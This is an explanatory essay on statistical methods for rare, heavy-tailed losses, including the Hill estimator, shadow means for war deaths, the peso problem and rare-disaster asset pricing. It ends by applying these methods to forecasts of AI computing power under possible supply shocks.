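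### The Hill estimator

Hill's estimator appears to offer much more precision. It takes the k largest observations, divides each by the next largest observation after them, and averages the logarithms:

H = (1/k) Σ ln(Y_i / Y_(k+1)).

This is the formula that Clauset and colleagues use for power laws, written in terms of ξ instead of α. The standard error of the estimate is ξ/√k, which is 0.11 when k = 20 and ξ = 0.5. That is a third of the error from fitting the generalised Pareto distribution.

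The gain comes from assuming that the tail is an exact power law from the threshold up. In the invented example, this holds only when ξ = 1. If Hill's estimator used every loss above one month, in large samples it would give 1.00 when ξ was 1, but 0.77 when ξ was 0.5 and 0.60 when ξ was 0. In the last case the true tail is exponential, but an analyst would report a fairly heavy one with a small standard error.

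Raising the threshold to three months reduces these last two values to 0.60 and 0.26. But only about five of the 20 observations would remain if ξ were 0.5, and about three if it were 0. Choosing a smaller k therefore reduces a bias that the analyst cannot see, but adds so much random error that the estimate is useless.

Analysts usually plot H against k and look for a flat stretch. Belzile and Davison's review calls this notoriously difficult, because the plot behaves like a random walk and can look flat by chance. For the Padua rainfall, one method used the largest 297 observations and estimated ξ = 0.37 and a 100-year level of 180 mm. A variant used 548 observations and estimated ξ = 0.51 and a 100-year level of 348 mm. Across all 21 methods in this group, most of them based on Hill's estimator, the estimated levels ranged from 48 to 348 mm.

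Clauset and colleagues' procedure was one of the 21. It gave ξ = 0.32 and a 100-year level of 146 mm, well above the 108 to 125 mm from the generalised Pareto fits. The review also cites a proof that the procedure tends to choose thresholds that are too high and that, in large samples, its average error is larger than Hill's estimator can achieve. These problems don't overturn the results for wars, because wars have a much heavier tail than rainfall, and *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) found in simulations that Hill's estimator does best when the tail is very heavy. But they are a reason to repeat the war estimates with a generalised Pareto fit before relying on their small standard errors.

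### Small-sample bias

The standard error measures only random scatter, not bias. Belzile and Davison (2020) simulated 13,000 samples at each of several sample sizes between 20 and 50 and compared estimates of ξ with the true value. For the generalised Pareto distribution, the typical estimate of ξ was too low, especially in the smallest samples. The estimates of σ were too high, which partly compensated, but extrapolation far into the tail still tended to underestimate extreme events.

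An analyst with 20 shocks should therefore suspect that the fitted tail is too thin, though the bias can differ for other methods. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) finds that small samples occasionally produce very high estimates of ξ for the generalised extreme value distribution. These estimates badly distort return levels, because return levels grow so quickly with ξ.

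The 2026 review includes a much larger set of simulations comparing methods of choosing a threshold. Even a method that used the true answer to pick the best threshold each time usually kept the top 10% to 13% of the data, which suggests that random error matters as much as the threshold. Maximum likelihood also became less accurate once ξ reached 0.5. Belzile and Davison say that such heavy tails are rare in applications, which is true of rainfall, but the estimates for war deaths and American blackouts correspond to a ξ of about 1.9 and 0.8. The most reassuring simulations therefore do not cover the cases that matter most here.

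### Better estimators and honest intervals

Probability-weighted moments avoid some of the instability of maximum likelihood. Hosking and Wallis developed the method for the generalised Pareto distribution in 1987. It uses two averages of the exceedances: the ordinary mean, m₀, and a weighted mean, m₁, in which each exceedance counts in proportion to the probability that another one would be larger. The estimates are

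ξ = 2 − m₀/(m₀ − 2m₁) and σ = 2m₀m₁/(m₀ − 2m₁).

For example, if m₀ = 2 and m₁ = 1/3, then ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1. One extreme value changes the estimates less than it would with ordinary moments, because the largest observation gets almost no weight in m₁ and no observation is squared.

The method of probability-weighted moments requires a finite mean. Its formula gives an estimate of ξ below 1 whatever the data, so an analyst who used it on war deaths would rule out an infinite mean without noticing. *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) compared it with maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method on simulated samples of 15, 50 and 100 observations. Probability-weighted moments performed poorly at every sample size when the tail was far from exponential, while the other two methods had fairly low errors.

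Profile likelihood improves the confidence interval without changing the estimate. For each possible return level, the analyst finds the ξ that makes the data most probable. The 95% interval contains every return level whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. It can extend much further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because a heavy tail is harder to rule out than a moderate one.

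Belzile and Davison tried this on daily rainfall at Maiquetía airport in Venezuela, using 142 exceedances from before a catastrophic storm in December 1999. They estimated the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years at 148 mm, with an interval from 109 to 247 mm. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is symmetric and could have badly understated the danger.

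In their simulations, the usual intervals missed the true value more often than they should have. With 20 yearly maxima, 99% intervals contained the true value only 81% to 85% of the time. With exceedances, the true value was above the upper limit in about 30% of samples, when it should have been above it in only 5%. The interval for ξ in the invented example is also of the usual kind, so it is only a rough guide.

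Profile likelihood did much better overall, but with exceedances its upper limit could still fail twice as often as it should, or more. A further correction reduced this problem in samples of about 50 or more, but with only 20 exceedances it overcorrected and made the intervals 1.75 to 2 times as wide. These methods reflect more accurately how little information the sample contains, but they don't add any.

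### Priors on the shape parameter

The other remedies use information from outside the sample. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for ξ, and multiplies it by the likelihood. In 2000, Martins and Stedinger proposed a version of this for small samples, and *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a similar method for heatwaves.

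Hydrologists can base their priors on evidence. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) reviews estimates from many rainfall stations. After an adjustment for record length, ξ varies between stations roughly as a normal distribution with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.045. Someone with a short record at a new station can reasonably assume its ξ lies in that range.

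The same prior would be badly unsuited to supply shocks. If we apply it to the invented record, treating the errors as normal and keeping σ at 1, the estimate of ξ falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and the 100-year level falls from 13 months to 6. The prior supplies about 98% of the weight, so the result almost entirely reflects rainfall.

A vaguer prior, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, would raise ξ to 0.66 and the level to 19 months. Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, expose the prior's influence by building each prior as if it came from a virtual sample. By the standard-error formula, the rainfall prior is equivalent to about 600 virtual observations and the vaguer one to about 16. An expert should use the rainfall prior only if they would claim to have seen about 600 comparable shocks.

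Priors that look cautious can exclude the dangerous cases. Climate scientists often restrict ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the heatwave study uses a prior within those limits that favours negative values. Both choices suit weather data, but they would rule out the fitted values for war deaths and blackouts regardless of the data. The penalised-complexity prior, also common, pulls ξ towards zero and excludes values of 1 or more. *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow* (2022) warns that a strong pull can distort the estimate when the true ξ is not close to zero.

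A prior also lets a forecaster average over the values of ξ that the data cannot distinguish. In the invented example, suppose someone thinks that 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally likely after seeing the record. A loss of at least 12 months would then occur about once every 56 years, compared with once every 85 years if ξ were known to be 0.5. Almost all of the risk comes from the two heavier tails, and most of it from ξ = 1, so using only the middle value would understate the risk.

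Expert judgement can also help with a shock that has not finished. Its final size is unknown, but it must be at least as large as the loss so far. *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information* (2019) combines such incomplete observations with expert opinion through a prior on the tail exponent. As the weight on the experts falls to zero, the estimate approaches Hill's. This method could include the helium shortage of 2026 before anyone knows how much output was lost, provided the experts have information that is not already in the data.

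### Pooling regions and event types

If ten regions had the same ξ and each had its own 20 shocks, an analyst could estimate ξ from all 200 shocks. The standard error at ξ = 0.5 would fall from 0.34 to 0.11, and the 95% interval would narrow to about 0.29 to 0.71. In the invented example, with σ still at 1, the 100-year level would lie between about 8 and 22 months.

Data can be pooled across regions that differ. *Improved return level estimation via a weighted likelihood, latent spatial extremes model* (2018) pools information across locations while letting their parameters vary. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) shrinks each local estimate of ξ towards a common value, with an adjustable strength that ranges from leaving the local estimates unchanged to giving every place the same ξ.

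Pooling fails if the places are less alike than the analyst assumes. Even for precipitation, high-elevation sites in the snow study often have a ξ near zero or below, while sites at sea level range from about 0.04 to 0.24. The power failures that Arul and colleagues studied varied between sites partly because some sites had more faults in their own equipment. Pooling blackouts with wars would be much worse, because a single ξ fitted to both would mostly reflect the milder, more common class.

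Shared shocks are also a problem, as they were for national contractions. If one war or financial crisis caused the largest loss in all ten regions, the standard error formula would still use n = 200, and the interval would be far too narrow.

### Older records

Older records add observations of the right kind of event, but the measurements are usually worse. Likelihood methods can combine records of different quality. For Venice, Belzile and Davison used the two highest sea levels of each year, except for 1922, where only the highest survives.

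The Venezuelan rainfall shows how much older data can matter. The storm of December 1999 dropped about 911 mm of rain in three days, and the resulting landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. An earlier analysis by Coles and Pericchi found that a simple fit to the yearly maxima from 1961 to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for such an event, though more sophisticated models gave much more reasonable answers. Yet a neighbouring station had recorded 529 mm in one day in February 1951, which would have given anyone who knew about it good reason to distrust the fit.

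Old figures may be wrong by a large factor. Mokhov's thesis deals with this by resampling the war data to see whether ξ changes much. Random errors of this kind are often tolerable, because ξ depends on the relative sizes of events across the whole tail. Selective survival of records is more harmful, because the tail will look too heavy if chroniclers recorded every catastrophe but left out many of the moderate events just above the threshold. One solution is to use a higher threshold for the older period, though this discards some of the observations that made the old records attractive.

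The date on which a record ends can also cause bias. The 1999 storm was the reason for Belzile and Davison's analysis, so when they added it to their data, they corrected for this by treating the record as one that would stop at the first day with more than 282 mm of rain. Without the correction, the data were compatible with a median 50-year maximum above the 410 mm that fell on the worst day (p = 0.095), but with it they were not (p = 0.019). A researcher who starts collecting data on supply shocks because of the 2026 helium shortage, and then counts that shortage as an ordinary observation, will overestimate the risk for the same reason.

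## Losses that have a ceiling

A war can't kill more people than are alive, and a supply can't fall by more than 100%. Such limits make the true mean loss finite even when the fitted ξ is 1 or more, but they aren't enough to calculate it. The average of the recorded losses is usually too low, because the record probably contains none of the rare losses near the ceiling that contribute most to the true mean. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) propose a way to estimate the true mean, which they call the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

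### The dual distribution

The method needs a lower bound L and an upper bound H. For wars, L is the smallest death toll in the data and H is the world's population, about 7.3 billion when they did this work. The analyst converts each observed loss Y into a new variable with no upper limit:

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)].

The conversion leaves a loss of L unchanged, but Z grows to infinity as Y approaches H. Taleb and Cirillo call the distribution of Z the dual distribution. In the table, where L is small enough to ignore, Z stays close to Y until a war kills a large share of humanity.

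| Share of the world's population killed | Deaths (Y) | Dual value (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 million | 73.4 million |
| 10% | 730 million | 769 million |
| 50% | 3.65 billion | 5.06 billion |
| 90% | 6.57 billion | 16.8 billion |
| 99% | 7.23 billion | 33.6 billion |

Since Z has no ceiling, the analyst can fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z above a threshold u in the usual way. The last step converts the fitted tail back into deaths, using

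Y = H − (H − L) e^(−(Z − L)/H),

and averages over it. The shadow mean of losses above u is

u + (H − u) e^c c^(1/ξ) Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c), where c = σ/(ξH).

Here Γ(a, c) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(a − 1) e^(−t) from c to infinity. The result is finite even when ξ is above 1, because no value of Z converts back into more than H deaths.

The conversion changes the Second World War's death toll by about half a per cent and the tolls of smaller wars by less, so it barely affects the estimates of ξ and σ. The ceiling matters only in the last step, where the fitted tail extends far beyond the data.

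### Two thousand years of conflict

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to wars. Their data, described more fully in their later chapter *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, cover 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60–61 AD to the war against the Islamic State. Nearly all killed at least 3,000 people. The death counts include civilians, unlike the battle deaths that Clauset analysed, and the list also includes some murderous regimes, such as Stalin's.

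Many of these figures are very uncertain. Estimates for the Second World War range from 48.5 to 85 million deaths, and those for the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion in China from about 13 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore created 100,000 alternative histories, in which each conflict's death toll was a random number between its lowest and highest estimates. The estimated tail weight hardly changed, either in this test or when they randomly left out some of the conflicts.

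It isn't always clear what counts as one conflict. Historians divide the Mongol invasions into 12 to 55 wars, and treating them as one event lasting more than a century would create an artificially large event. Cirillo and Taleb split any event longer than 25 years into shorter ones.

These checks are less reassuring about errors that all go in the same direction. If chroniclers regularly exaggerated the largest massacres, for example, every alternative history would contain that bias.

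For the raw death tolls, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ = 1.50 above a threshold of 25,000 deaths. After rescaling each war to today's population, they found ξ = 1.59 above 145,000. These values correspond to α = 1.67 and α = 1.63. Both tails are slightly lighter than Clauset's (α = 1.53) but still heavy enough that the mean would be infinite if deaths had no limit.

For the raw data, the bounded fit implies that 1% of conflicts kill at least 26.8 million people and 0.1% kill at least 801 million. These are shares of conflicts, not probabilities per year. The ceiling has little effect on either figure, but it matters much more for the rescaled data. With the ceiling, the deadliest 0.1% of conflicts each kill at least 4.75 billion people. Without it, that threshold would be nearly 8 billion, which is more than the world's population.

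### From three times the sample mean to one and a half

Using the rescaled data, Cirillo and Taleb found that the shadow mean was 1.57 times the sample mean for conflicts with more than 1 million deaths, and 2.38 times for those with more than 50 million. The claim that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean comes from these results.

The chapter gives the two means above 50 million as 28.22 million and 67.17 million, but numbers above 50 million can't average 28 million. The fitted parameters imply a shadow mean of about 675 million, so the printed figures are almost certainly in tens of millions. The change of units doesn't affect the ratios.

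The first version of the study, from 2015, found a much larger gap, with a shadow mean three to four times the sample mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) still says "at least three times". The published study's abstract claims only that the tail mean is considerably larger than the sample mean "for large thresholds".

A change in the fitted tail explains most of the difference. The first version used a ξ of about 1.9 for the rescaled data, compared with 1.59 later. For conflicts with more than 500,000 deaths, the change in parameters lowers the shadow mean from about 93 million to about 49 million. The ratio of shadow mean to sample mean nearly halves, although the wars are the same. That ratio is therefore too unstable to apply to other kinds of loss, and even for wars it depends on the threshold and on whether the data are rescaled. With the raw data and a threshold of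 25,000, the later parameters give a shadow mean of 7.8 million, more than four times the sample mean of about 1.8 million.

### How much the ceiling matters

When ξ is above 1 and the ceiling H is far above the threshold, the shadow mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1 − 1/ξ). For the raw data the exponent is about a third, so raising the ceiling tenfold roughly doubles the mean.

| Assumed ceiling H | Shadow mean above 25,000 deaths |
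|---|---|
| 73 million | 1.6 million |
| 730 million | 3.5 million |
| 7.3 billion | 7.8 million |
| 73 billion | 17 million |

An error of 10% in H would change the mean by only about 3%, so for wars the ceiling adds little uncertainty. The estimate of ξ adds more. With about 335 conflicts above the threshold, it has a standard error of about 0.14 and a 95% interval from 1.23 to 1.77. Across this interval, with σ held fixed, the shadow mean ranges from 2.7 million to 18 million.

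About 85% of the central estimate of 7.8 million comes from conflicts deadlier than the Second World War, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 73 million deaths. Their fit implies about three conflicts of at least this size in the period, but the record contains one. That shortfall could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that the tail bends downwards well before the ceiling, in which case the shadow mean is too high.

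### Rescaling to today's population

The world's population was far smaller for most of the last 2,000 years, so an ancient war could not have killed 7.3 billion people. Rescaling tries to solve this problem by dividing a war's deaths by the world's population at the time and multiplying by today's, which gives every war the same ceiling. A war that killed 1 million people in a world of 1 billion would count as 7.3 million deaths.

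This has a much larger effect than any reasonable change in H. The death toll exceeded by 1% of conflicts rises from 26.8 million to 198 million, and the average wait between conflicts with at least 50 million deaths falls from 372 years to 104.

Rescaling assumes that wars kill a stable share of humanity rather than a stable number of people. Clauset objects that this treats every person as contributing equally and independently to violence, wherever they live, so that doubling Canada's population would increase the deaths in a war in Yemen. *No peace in our time?*, a critical response to the first version of the study, disagrees, arguing that if violence per person stays the same, a larger population should produce more wars above any fixed death toll.

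Clauset's objection is strong for regional wars, which have little to do with the size of the world's population, but weaker for a war that could approach the ceiling, because that war would have to involve most of humanity. Neither version of the data is right for every size of war, so it makes sense to calculate the risk with both.

### Other ways to impose a ceiling

Taleb and Cirillo compare their method with two simpler ones. Hard truncation removes the part of the power law above H and scales up the rest so that the probabilities still add up to one. An absorbing barrier moves the probability above H to H itself, so any war with a modeled death toll above the world population is counted as killing everyone. Taleb and Cirillo dislike the abrupt break that these methods create at H.

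They also claim that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, but on their own war data it gives a lower one. With the raw parameters, truncation gives a mean of 5.8 million, the dual distribution 7.8 million and the absorbing barrier 8.8 million. The first version of the study also found a lower mean with truncation. The differences are modest, but we can't tell from the data which of the three is best, because no recorded war came anywhere near the ceiling.

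A log-normal has a finite mean even without a ceiling on losses. The median conflict in the data killed 40,000 people, and a quarter killed more than 182,000. A log-normal with the same median and upper quartile has a mean of only about 500,000, less than half the average of the whole sample, and puts the top 1% of conflicts at 7.4 million deaths or more instead of 26.8 million. This is a rough match rather than a proper fit, and it probably makes the tail too thin. But switching from a power law to a log-normal can change the mean far more than switching from one bounded power law to another.

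The shape of the tail near the ceiling matters most for near-total losses. For economic contractions, Barro and Jin assume that z = 1/(1 − b) follows a power law, where b is the share lost. The dual variable is close to H ln z, so Taleb and Cirillo assume that the logarithm of z has a power-law tail, which gives z a much heavier tail. With Barro and Jin's upper exponent for consumption, a loss of 99% is about 14,000 times as rare as a loss of 90%. Under a dual distribution with ξ = 1.5, it is only 1.6 times as rare. We can't determine from records of moderate losses which assumption is better for the loss of almost all advanced chip production.

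### The depth and duration of a loss

A supply loss has a ceiling on its depth, the share of normal supply missing at a given time, but no comparable limit on its duration. Taleb and Cirillo mention a similar problem in reinsurance, where almost every contract caps the claim but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same risk. Monthly losses in a long shortage add up in the same way, even though the loss in any one month cannot exceed a month's normal supply.

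If a shock removes a constant share b of a supply for T months, the total loss is bT months of normal supply. A complete three-month halt removes three months of supply. Damage to Qatar's helium plants reportedly cut annual exports by 14% for up to five years, which could remove up to 8.4 months of normal exports.

Since b can't exceed 1, bT can't exceed T. The total loss can therefore have a heavy tail only if the duration does. If T follows a power law with exponent α and b is fixed, then for large x

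Pr(bT ≥ x) = b^(α − 1) Pr(T ≥ x).

The depth of a shock changes how often large losses occur but not the exponent. With α = 2, a shock that removes 10% of supply is a tenth as likely to result in the loss of a year's supply as one that removes all of it, but doubling the loss halves the probability in both cases. If a chokepoint model estimates depth, its losses can't follow a power law all the way to 100%, and it may leave out duration, which has the heavy tail.

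Long shortages may become shallower as buyers find substitutes and other producers expand. If the average depth falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the duration, the total loss grows only as √T. A duration with α = 2 then produces a total loss with α = 3, which has a finite mean. To estimate the loss, we therefore need to know both how long a disruption lasts and how quickly the rest of the industry adapts.

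Wars provide weak evidence on duration. Clauset reports that 79% of interstate wars since 1823 ended within about two years of starting. A power law that starts at one year and matches this figure gives about a 0.6% chance that a war lasts ten years or more. An exponential distribution that starts at zero and matches the same figure gives 0.04%. Neither distribution describes how long chips would be scarce, because trade can resume before a war ends and a destroyed plant can take years to replace afterwards.

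An analyst could also put a ceiling on how long a shortage lasts, but would have much less basis for choosing it than for wars, where H is the number of people alive. Suppose shortages last at least one month and have the same α of 1.67 as the raw war deaths. The average shortage then lasts 9.7 months if none can last more than five years, and 23 months if the limit is 50 years. Choosing between these limits requires estimating how long the world would take to rebuild the lost capacity or learn to do without it.

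## The peso problem, or calibrating a shock missing from the record

Extreme value methods need at least a few exceedances. No war has yet stopped most of the world's advanced chip production, so a forecaster who averages over the years on record will give such a war no weight. Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s in the market for Mexican pesos.

### The devaluation that had not happened yet

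From 1954 until August 1976, the Mexican government fixed the peso at 12.5 to the dollar, or 8 cents. Traders could agree on a price for pesos to be delivered some months later, called the forward price. For long stretches the forward price was below 8 cents, yet the peso was still worth 8 cents at delivery. Then the government let the peso float, and it soon fell to about 5 cents. The forward price had reflected the risk of a devaluation, so traders seemed to be repeatedly wrong in data that ended before the devaluation happened.

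The economist Kenneth Rogoff studied this pattern in an unpublished 1977 manuscript and in his doctoral thesis. In *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, Krasker (1980) argued that standard tests of forward market efficiency can fail when there is a small chance of an event that would greatly change the exchange rate. His article appeared more than 14 years before the Mexican devaluation of 20 December 1994 (Gruben, 1996, *Policy Priorities and the Mexican Exchange Rate Crisis*), to which some accounts trace the term.

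An example shows why the traders could have been right. Suppose that each quarter there was a 5% chance of a fall from 8 cents to 5. The expected value of a peso at the end of the quarter was 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.85 cents. If the forward price equalled this, it would be 0.15 cents too low in every quiet quarter and 2.85 cents too high in the quarter of the devaluation. The errors from 19 quiet quarters and one devaluation would cancel out. But there is a 38% chance that 19 quarters pass with no devaluation, and a researcher with only those data would find 19 errors in the same direction.

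More generally, let p be the probability of the event in each period, m₀ the mean of some quantity in periods without the event, and m₁ its mean in periods with it. The true mean is

E[Y] = (1 − p)m₀ + p m₁.

If the sample contains no event, its average estimates m₀, and the bias is

m₀ − E[Y] = p(m₀ − m₁).

In the example, this is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 cents. For a given p, more quiet data leave the bias unchanged but reduce the calculated standard error, so the estimate looks increasingly precise.

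The discussion paper *Peso Problems* defines the term more broadly, as any situation where the possibility of a sudden shift in the distribution of future shocks affects what people rationally expect.

### Did investors fear a depression that never came?

The best-known use of the idea concerns share prices. American shares returned about 7% a year more than Treasury bills over the last century (Ghosh and Julliard, 2012, *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*). A standard economic model with plausible attitudes to risk produces a premium of less than 1% a year. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott called the difference between the two figures the equity premium puzzle in 1985.

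Thomas Rietz proposed a solution three years later. He suggested that investors might have demanded high returns because they feared another collapse like the Great Depression. No such collapse hit the United States after the Second World War, so they earned those returns without suffering the loss they feared.

Sönksen and Grammig (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Multi-Period Disaster Risk*, write out what this does to a sample without disasters. Let R be the return on shares minus the return on bills, and let m be the value investors place on an extra dollar, which is higher when they are poor. Then

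E[mR | no disaster] = −p E[mR | disaster]/(1 − p).

If disasters were impossible, the right-hand side would be zero, and economists could test that condition on calm data. But if p is positive, the condition does not hold, and the test will reject a model that may be true.

For example, suppose disasters strike in 1.7% of years and cut both consumption and share prices by 29%, while bills keep their value. Economists often assume that m is proportional to consumption to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. If γ = 4 and m is 1 in calm years, an extra dollar is worth (1/0.71)⁴ ≈ 3.9 times as much in a disaster. Shares must then earn a premium over bills of about 2% a year in calm years, although the average loss from disasters is only 0.5% a year. If disasters cut consumption and share prices by 50% instead, the premium would be about 14%. Because the premium depends so heavily on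 the largest disasters, Barro and Jin later studied how disaster sizes are distributed.

Danthine and Donaldson extended the idea to a standard model of the business cycle by adding a very small chance of a depression. In *Non-Falsified Expectations and General Equilibrium Asset Pricing* (1998), they compared the model's full range of outcomes with what an observer would see if no depression occurred. One version produced a premium of 6.2% with people who were only moderately averse to risk. In *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the CCAPM*, Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf found that an economist who estimates people's risk aversion and patience from a sample without disasters can get implausible values even if the true values are ordinary.

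Mehra and Prescott were not persuaded by Rietz. In a 1988 reply, quoted in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011), they asked for more historical evidence and said that the theory's supporters had to identify the possible disasters and measure their probability. Otherwise the depression was an ad hoc assumption, since Rietz could choose whatever size and probability produced the right premium.

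### Pooling a century of disasters

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, answered by looking at other countries. He searched the records of 35 countries over 100 years for every fall of at least 15% in GDP per person, measuring each from start to finish even when it lasted several years. He left out five contractions that followed the world wars, because they mostly reflected cuts in military spending rather than consumption. That left 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, or 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%. Twenty-four were at least 30%, and ten were at least 45%.

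These results show that one country's record can be misleading. By Barro's count, Britain, Switzerland, Brazil, Colombia and India had no disasters during the century. If disasters struck each country independently at the average rate, we would expect about six of the 35 countries to escape by luck, so five is not surprising. A record can also mislead by starting too late. Taiwan's GDP per person fell by 51% between 1942 and 1945, but a record starting in 1950 would show no disaster there for the rest of the century.

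Pooling adds less information than 60 independent disasters would, because the two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of the 60. If all 60 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly probability would be about 1.3% to 2.2%. Barro also offers another count, of just three global shocks in the century, or 3% a year, for which the interval is 0.6% to 8.8%. This wider range is more relevant to AI, because a shock that hit one country's economy might leave the world's supply of chips and money largely intact.

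Barro and Ursua describe a later data set that fills many gaps and adds several countries with difficult histories, such as China, Russia and Turkey. It contains 183 falls of at least 10% in GDP per person across 40 countries, and 125 in consumption across 28. They criticise economists' reliance on American data, because the United States has had a mostly calm history apart from the early 1930s.

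Even with this much data, the probability depends on what counts as a disaster. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Barro, Nakamura and colleagues, 2009) fits a model in which disasters can last several years, hit several countries together and partly reverse. Only very severe contractions are classed as disasters, and their estimated probability is 1.4% a year. They last about six years on average, and consumption falls by 33% in the short run but only 15% in the long run. An earlier calibration by Barro and Ursúa, which also counted smaller falls, used a probability of 3.6%. So an analyst who takes a probability from this literature also has to use the definition of severity behind it.

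### How often would disasters have to come?

Ghosh and Julliard tested whether disasters of the recorded sizes could explain the premium. Most statistical methods give each year in the sample equal weight, which is a mistake if disasters are under-represented. Ghosh and Julliard let the probability of each kind of year differ from its frequency in the data, and looked for the smallest change that would reconcile the model with the returns. The model still required very high risk aversion, both in the United States and in eight other rich countries.

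They then added the sizes of disasters from around the world. Disasters of these sizes could explain the premium only if one came every 6 to 10 years. The usual calibration is one every 59 years, based on Barro's probability of 1.7% a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how long disasters last. Earlier calibrations treated a fall that took several years as if it had happened in one. In the example above, a sudden fall of 29% requires a premium of about 2%. If consumption and share prices fell by the same total amount in equal steps over four years, the premium would be only about 0.8%, because people would never be much poorer than they were the year before.

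Ghosh and Julliard also used the peso problem to argue against Rietz's explanation. They took the distributions that would explain the premium with low risk aversion, chose the one closest to the data, and used it to generate artificial histories as long as the real one. Few of these histories contained an equity premium puzzle. So if the explanation is correct, the puzzle in the real data was an unlikely outcome.

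Later work is more favourable to Rietz. Sönksen and Grammig estimated the frequency and course of disasters from many countries, then used simulated disasters to correct the condition they tested on American data. They let disasters last several periods and still found plausible risk aversion, with γ around 1.5. They argue that their conclusion differs from Ghosh and Julliard's because they used a more flexible description of preferences, which separates aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. Barro and colleagues reached a similar view in 2009. With the simpler preferences, share prices in their model surged implausibly at the start of a disaster because people rushed to save.

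The dispute is therefore largely about how investors value losses. It gives no reason to doubt the historical record of disasters, which a forecaster can use without taking a position on the equity premium.

### What can 15 quiet years rule out?

If the probability of an event is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

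p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a 15-year record with no shocks, p_max is about 18%. The table gives the bound for other periods and the chance of seeing no shocks if the true probability is 1%, 5% or 10% a year.

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on yearly probability | Chance of no event if p = 1% | If p = 5% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 15 | 18% | 86% | 46% | 21% |
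| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

If a shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 46% chance of seeing none in 15 years. A 15-year record with no shock is less than twice as likely at an annual risk of 1% as at 5%, so it hardly helps to choose between them. It is strong evidence only against very high risks, such as one shock every three years.

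These bounds also assume that the risk is constant. If a rivalry between two countries has become more dangerous, quiet years from before the change are weak evidence about the present risk. And an empty record provides no information about severity, because it contains no losses from which to estimate α or ξ.

A Bayesian analyst can replace the upper bound with a full distribution for p, but only by starting from a prior. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which treats prior knowledge as if it came from earlier observations. If the prior is equivalent to a events in N years, its mean is a/N. After n more years with no event, the mean becomes

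a/(N + n).

The next table applies this to 15 empty years with three different priors.

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after 15 empty years | Chance of at least one event in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of p equally likely (1 event in 2 years) | 50% | 5.9% | 38% |
| Barro's three global shocks in 100 years | 3% | 2.6% | 22% |
| One event in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.099% | 1% |

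The prior that treats every value of p as equally likely starts with an expected risk of 50% a year, so it isn't neutral. It carries the weight of only two virtual years of data, and it leaves a large risk after 15 quiet years. Those years barely change the estimates from the other two priors. The three analysts have seen the same record, but their estimates of the risk over the next decade range from 1% to 38%.

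As with priors on ξ, counting the virtual observations shows how much knowledge a prior implies. Nobody has the equivalent of 1,000 years of experience with wars over chip plants, although an engineer might have that much with some mechanical failures.

### The quiet sample behind AI forecasts

AI training compute has grown rapidly since the early 2010s, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, so forecasters have about 15 years of data. Those years include a pandemic, and the helium shortage of 2026 may become the first useful observation of a supply shock. But no war or depression in that period has destroyed a large share of the world's computing power.

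Some of the trends that forecasters use are much shorter. One method in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. Surveys of Anthropic employees put this at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. The forecasters thought this growth was unusually fast, so they did not simply extend it, but they had no long record to use instead.

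A trend fitted to such data estimates m₀, growth in the absence of a large shock. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a shock that delays AI computing power by 12 months. A forecast based on the trend omits an expected 0.6 months of delay per year, or six months over a decade. There is a 60% chance that no shock of this kind occurs in that decade, so the trend could forecast the most likely outcome well but the average outcome poorly. If delays follow a power law with an α of 2 or less and have no ceiling, the expected delay it omits is infinite.

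The forecast's stated uncertainty can be wrong for the same reason. If it is based on how far past observations lie from the trend, it reflects only the ordinary variation in years without a shock.

In their August update, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead now say explicitly that their forecasts assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They acknowledge that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary material had implied an adjustment for slowdowns with non-technical causes, while some of them had assumed there would be none. They think a conditional forecast is more informative than trying to estimate how likely various slowdowns are.

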